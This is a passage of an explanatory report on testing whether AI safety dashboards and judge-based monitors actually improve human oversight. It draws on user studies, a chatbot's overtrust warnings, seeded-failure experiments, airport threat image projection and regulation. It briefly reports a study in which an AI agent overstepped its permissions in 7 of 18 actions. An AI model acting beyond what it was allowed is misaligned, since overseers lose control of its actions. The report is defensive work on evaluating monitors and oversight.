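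People can read a coloured score correctly and still learn little about the model. Quériaux and colleagues used VERA to test four models, whose overall scores ranged from 58.9 to 67.0 out of 100. All four fell in the orange band, which runs from 40 to 70. The researchers describe the band limits as policy choices. Two components gave every model the same score and together contributed 34.6 points to each total. The privacy test scanned a fixed set of documents instead of the model's output, and a simplified robustness test gave all four models full marks. VERA flags the simplified test in its detailed table, but a reviewer who looks only at the gauge would not see that. The bands also differ only by colour, which the researchers acknowledge is a problem for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

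Quériaux and colleagues say that their questions tested reading, not the quality of decisions. The evidence for another dashboard is even weaker, because it consists of what users said about their own understanding. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that grades AI models on the four risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Users can switch from average to worst-case results, which lowers the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points.

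After exploring the dashboard freely, 21 volunteers rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, but only ten did for understanding what it does not represent. Nobody tested their actual understanding. The second figure is still worrying, because people tend to overrate their understanding, and an operator who does not know a score's limits may take a "B+" for loss of control as permission to deploy.

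### A warning that people ignored

Designers might try to address such limits with a warning. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to detect when users trust it too much. It estimates a user's trust, mainly from whether the user accepts its answers, and compares this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Researchers supplied much of the evidence for the second estimate by recording faults, some of which they had caused deliberately. If trust was too high, the screen displayed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

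Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. On 26 of these steps, the system rated the user's trust as too high and displayed only the warning. Its estimate of the user's trust did not change on 21 of the 26. The study had no comparison group without warnings, and the estimate might miss users who checked an answer more carefully but still accepted it. But the result agrees with Skitka's finding that adding "Verify" to an automated aid's instructions did not reduce errors.

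The researchers could also have the chatbot explain or correct its answer. Extra explanations often raised trust, including on three of the four steps where the chatbot gave them to users who already trusted it too much. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on all six steps where users had trusted the chatbot too much. But they did so by improving the answer, and users' trust also rose on three of those steps.

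## How can a dashboard be tested before anyone relies on it?

The retailer needs to test its "harmful content rate" tile before operators depend on it. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because if the retailer finds out early that the judge is bad, it doesn't need to run an experiment with operators.

### The decision and the claim

The retailer first writes down what an operator will do in response to the tile. For example, if the day's rate exceeds 3%, the operator reads 30 of the flagged replies within an hour and, if they share a fault, sends the affected questions to human staff. The plan should also cover what operators will do when the tile is green. If they will stop reading the ten random conversations they now open each morning, the tile has to be at least as good a check as that reading. If nobody can name a decision that the tile would change, the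 retailer can leave it out and skip the testing.

The retailer also writes down what the tile's score means, such as "about this share of the day's replies meets our written definition of harmful content". That is much narrower than "the chatbot is safe". NIST's *Measure*, a guide for organisations that manage AI risks, advises them to document which risks they will not measure and why. The retailer would include bad medical advice among these risks, since the judge's definitions do not cover it.

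At this stage the retailer should also decide which results would make it remove the tile. It might remove it if the judge catches fewer than 60% of harmful replies, or if operators catch no more failures with the tile than without it. A team that waits for the results before deciding can usually find something encouraging in them, such as faster decisions or a gain in one subgroup. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance, so they call their comparison of four approval screens exploratory. The rule also has to cover unclear results, and leaving the tile out is the safer default because the tile takes up attention and may falsely reassure people.

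### Fresh cases, graded blind

Next, people grade replies from the retailer's own chatbot, preferably ones written after the vendor finished tuning the judge. The graders should not see the judge's scores, because someone who knows that a reply scored 6 may keep looking until they find harm in it. Two people should grade each reply. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work before anyone can test the judge against it.

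A random sample would contain few harmful replies, so it is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged replies separately and mix them before grading. In the invented example below, the judge has scored all 300,000 replies from one month.

| | Replies in the month | Graded by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 6,000 | 300 | 150 | 3,000 |
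| Not flagged | 294,000 | 1,500 | 5 | 980 |
| Total | 300,000 | 1,800 | 155 | 3,980 |

The tile would show 2%, while the estimated true rate is 1.3%. Half of the flagged replies are harmful, and the judge flags about 75% of all harmful replies (3,000 of 3,980). But the 75% depends heavily on the five harmful replies that graders found among the unflagged ones. Allowing only for chance in that count, the judge's sensitivity could be from 57% to 90%, so the retailer cannot yet tell whether the judge meets the 60% minimum. If graders read 6,000 unflagged replies and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to between 66% and 83%.

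### A silent run

The judge and the tile then run on live traffic for several weeks, with the tile hidden from the operators on duty. The retailer records when the tile turns red and compares those times with problems discovered in other ways, such as through complaints. If operators could see the tile, they would search harder on red days and find more problems, which would make the tile seem more predictive than it is. Someone outside the operators' team still needs to see the tile, so that the retailer can respond to serious harm during the test.

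A silent run can show that a tile is accurate but too slow. If the tile usually turns red a day after the first complaints arrive, operators gain little from it.

Replaying old data takes less work. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for chemical plants and similar sites, suggests taking the alarms from the past month or year and working out how they would have looked with a proposed change. The retailer could replay its stored scores to compare a limit of 2% with one of 3%, though this would not show how operators would have reacted.

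### With and without the tile

For the next test, the retailer randomly gives some operators their usual screen and others the same screen with the tile added. Each operator works through recorded traffic hour by hour and decides what to do about each hour. Most hours are ordinary, but some contain a seeded failure, which the testers planted to see whether operators catch it. Because the traffic is recorded, missing a failure doesn't harm any customers.

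The seeded failures should include some that turn the tile red and some that leave it green. If they all turned it red, the tile would almost certainly look helpful. Failures that leave it green test whether a green tile makes operators check less, as Skitka's students did with the automated aid. Suppose that operators without the tile catch half of all failures. With the tile, they catch 80% of the failures that turn it red but only 30% of those that leave it green. The tile then helps overall only if more than 40% of real failures turn it red, a share that the retailer can estimate from the silent run. The tile should also be red during some ordinary hours, to test how often operators restrict the chatbot unnecessarily.

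A third group could replace the operators with a rule that sends questions to human staff whenever the tile turns red. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective: people take over when the AI fails, they detect its errors, or the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Comparing the third group with the operators who have the tile tests a version of the last of these. If the rule alone does as well as those operators, the retailer has no evidence that their judgement adds anything on these cases.

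### What to count

The main results are the share of seeded failures that operators catch and the share of ordinary hours in which they wrongly restrict the chatbot. The catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful restrictions. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies this principle to AI models that supervise other agents. It subtracts a penalty for interruptions from each supervisor's score and counts false alarms on runs that would have succeeded. The five supervisors it tested ranked in the same order at every penalty size it tried. A company that is unsure how heavily to penalize needless interruptions could also recalculate its own results with several penalties.

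A small study will often find "no significant difference" in wrongful stops even if there is one, so the retailer should decide in advance how large an increase it could accept and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the approval rate for harmless requests was 1.7 percentage points lower with the reorganised screen than with the log. The interval runs from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher, so they say they cannot claim that the reorganised screen keeps approvals within five points of the log's rate.

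Time matters because an operator who needs ten minutes per case will skip most cases on a busy day. Confidence matters most when the operator is wrong, because a confident operator will not ask a colleague, as a doubtful one might. The Brier score, a common summary, is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower scores are better. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the score fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the reorganised screen. But an average can improve because people became surer of their correct decisions, so the retailer should report confidence on wrong decisions separately.

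Companies often measure clicks, approvals and satisfaction instead, because their software already records them or a short survey can collect them, but none of these shows whether operators catch failures. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, many of the people who missed defects would have looked diligent if judged by their clicks. The researchers conclude that activity, confidence and a correct final result are each insufficient on their own to show that someone is overseeing an agent. A correct result may only mean that the agent made no mistake.

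Approval rates are an ambiguous test of a dashboard. Operators who approve less may only be blocking more good work, and those who keep approving may be tired, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests.

Users' satisfaction and trust can rise without their decisions improving. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) had 177 experts use either a face-matching tool or a document-summarising tool. Each tool had two versions, one designed to score well on a nine-item checklist for trustworthy AI and the other to score badly. The versions designed to score well generally received higher checklist ratings, and people who gave higher ratings also reported more trust. But the researchers warn that higher ratings may not lead to better performance by the person and the tool together.

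### How many decisions the test needs

A test that is too small will probably be inconclusive even if the tile works. The difference between the log and the reorganised screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 32.5% against 24.2% of unsafe requests approved, is a realistic size of effect to plan for. If all decisions are independent, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

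p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.403 / 0.0069, or about 460 decisions per group. Only decisions about seeded failures count towards the 460.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. To allow for this, the retailer multiplies the number of decisions needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of these decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With six decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so each group needs about 920 decisions from 153 people. Hossain and colleagues had 120 from 20 people. If the true effect was as large as the one they observed and the correlation was 0.2, their study had about a 17%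 chance of detecting it.

Even if each person makes twelve decisions, a group still needs about 122 people, and no number of decisions per person brings that below about 92. Few retailers have that many operators. A retailer with eight could have each of them work both with and without the tile, in random order, so that differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. Each operator would then need to face about 46 seeded failures with the tile and 46 without, assuming the tile helps them all about equally. The result would apply to those eight people and might not hold for other operators.

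A retailer that cares only about large effects can run a much smaller test. Detecting a fall in missed failures from 50% to 25% takes about 19 people per group, again with six decisions each.

### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have used seeded failures for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had inserted one. Airports use the share of inserted threats that a screener detects, called the hit rate, to decide who needs more training.

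The most detailed check of this method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million inserted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the hit rates with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The hit rate is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overestimates how much they detect, since they found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images.

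One reason may be that some inserted images look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats. Similarly, an operator could learn to recognize seeded chatbot failures because they all have the same date format. Testers should therefore base seeded failures on real ones and check whether operators can tell them apart from genuine traffic.

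Judging one person also takes many seeded failures. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for an individual need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 on average. As the average hit rate rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. A retailer that seeds two failures a week for each operator would need about two years to collect 214. It could evaluate a display or a whole team much sooner than it could fairly rank individual operators.

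The method also makes targets artificially common. The airport's system aimed to insert a fake threat into 2.9% of bags, while real bombs and guns are extremely rare. This is partly deliberate, because people overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and frequent fake threats are meant to keep screeners looking. But the hit rate then measures how well people perform when they expect to find something. If the retailer seeds failures for a month and then stops, it cannot assume that its operators will stay as alert.

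Experiments on AI oversight use much higher failure rates, probably because low rates require many more cases. Half of the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) an agent overstepped in 7 of its 18 actions. At the airport's rate, collecting 920 decisions on seeded failures would take about 32,000 cases per group. A workable compromise is to compare displays at a high rate first, then keep seeding a few failures into everyday work to see whether the benefit lasts.

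The airport studies don't show how often screeners stopped bags wrongly, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags without an inserted threat, and many of those had broken other rules, such as those on liquids. Buser and colleagues also warn that feedback may mislead screeners who only ever meet fake threats, who may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing. An operator who flags a reply and reads "this was not a test" should therefore have to investigate it as a possible real failure.

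Covert tests cover more of the security process, including bag searches and pat-downs. The retailer could similarly have testers pose as customers and provoke harmful replies, which would also reveal gaps in the logs and errors by the judge. Such tests need careful records. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some airports had not submitted required test data on their screeners. The US agency in charge of airport security had also found that the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes were unreliable.

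### Testing again after a change

The results apply only to the combination of chatbot, judge and threshold that was tested. A new chatbot model may fail in new ways, so people need to grade fresh replies even if the judge is the same. To test a new judge, the retailer can start with replies that people have already graded, but it also needs some that the vendor has never seen. It can preview a new threshold by applying it to stored scores. If this produces many more or fewer red days, the retailer also needs to repeat the experiment with operators, because people respond differently to a tile that is often red. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that plants put every alarm change through an approval process, and a similar rule would stop a developer from changing the threshold without telling the operators.

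### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

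These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary customer service chatbot would usually fall outside both groups.

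Article 14 sets no test of whether a display improves decisions. A company might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the user manual, although such reminders did little in Skitka's experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The standards could add detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

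NIST's guidance is closer to the test described above, but it is voluntary. It recommends that organisations demonstrate construct validity, measure false positives and false negatives where they use the system, and keep checking its outputs as new correct answers become available. It also suggests that they document whether they tested that user interfaces "served their intended purposes". A company could report that it had done this after a usability test that checked only whether people read the tile correctly. NIST is revising the framework this guidance belongs to.

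Industrial alarm standards contain firmer numbers. The main ones are ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants. The last appeared in a fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's guide, which predates that edition, summarises their targets for each operator:

| Measure | Target |
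|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Time in an "alarm flood", such as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes | under 1% |

The first target reflects the time an operator needs to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond. According to the guide, the targets suit large plants with a central control room, and other industries should adjust them.

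A monitor can meet the target for the average alert rate and still be nearly useless. The earlier monitor with a precision of 0.9% raised about 1,009 alerts a month, of which only 9 were real. One operator working 160 hours a month would get an alert about every ten minutes, which meets the target. The targets limit the operator's workload but do not measure the quality of decisions. Neither the targets nor Article 14 nor NIST's guidance requires proof that a display helps people make better decisions.

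### No direct trial so far

Two non-exhaustive searches of research papers from 2026 found no trial that compared operators' decisions on a live AI system with and without a safety dashboard, though a company may have run one without publishing it. This fits the literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial tasks and indirect measures.

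The sepsis trial in Cleveland is a better model for a direct test than most of the AI studies, because it was a randomised trial of a live alert with real patients. A company with many customer service teams could similarly introduce its dashboard to a few randomly chosen teams at a time and compare how quickly teams with and without it stop a harmful fault. The number of teams would limit the precision of the result, since operators who share a screen and a manager are likely to make similar decisions.
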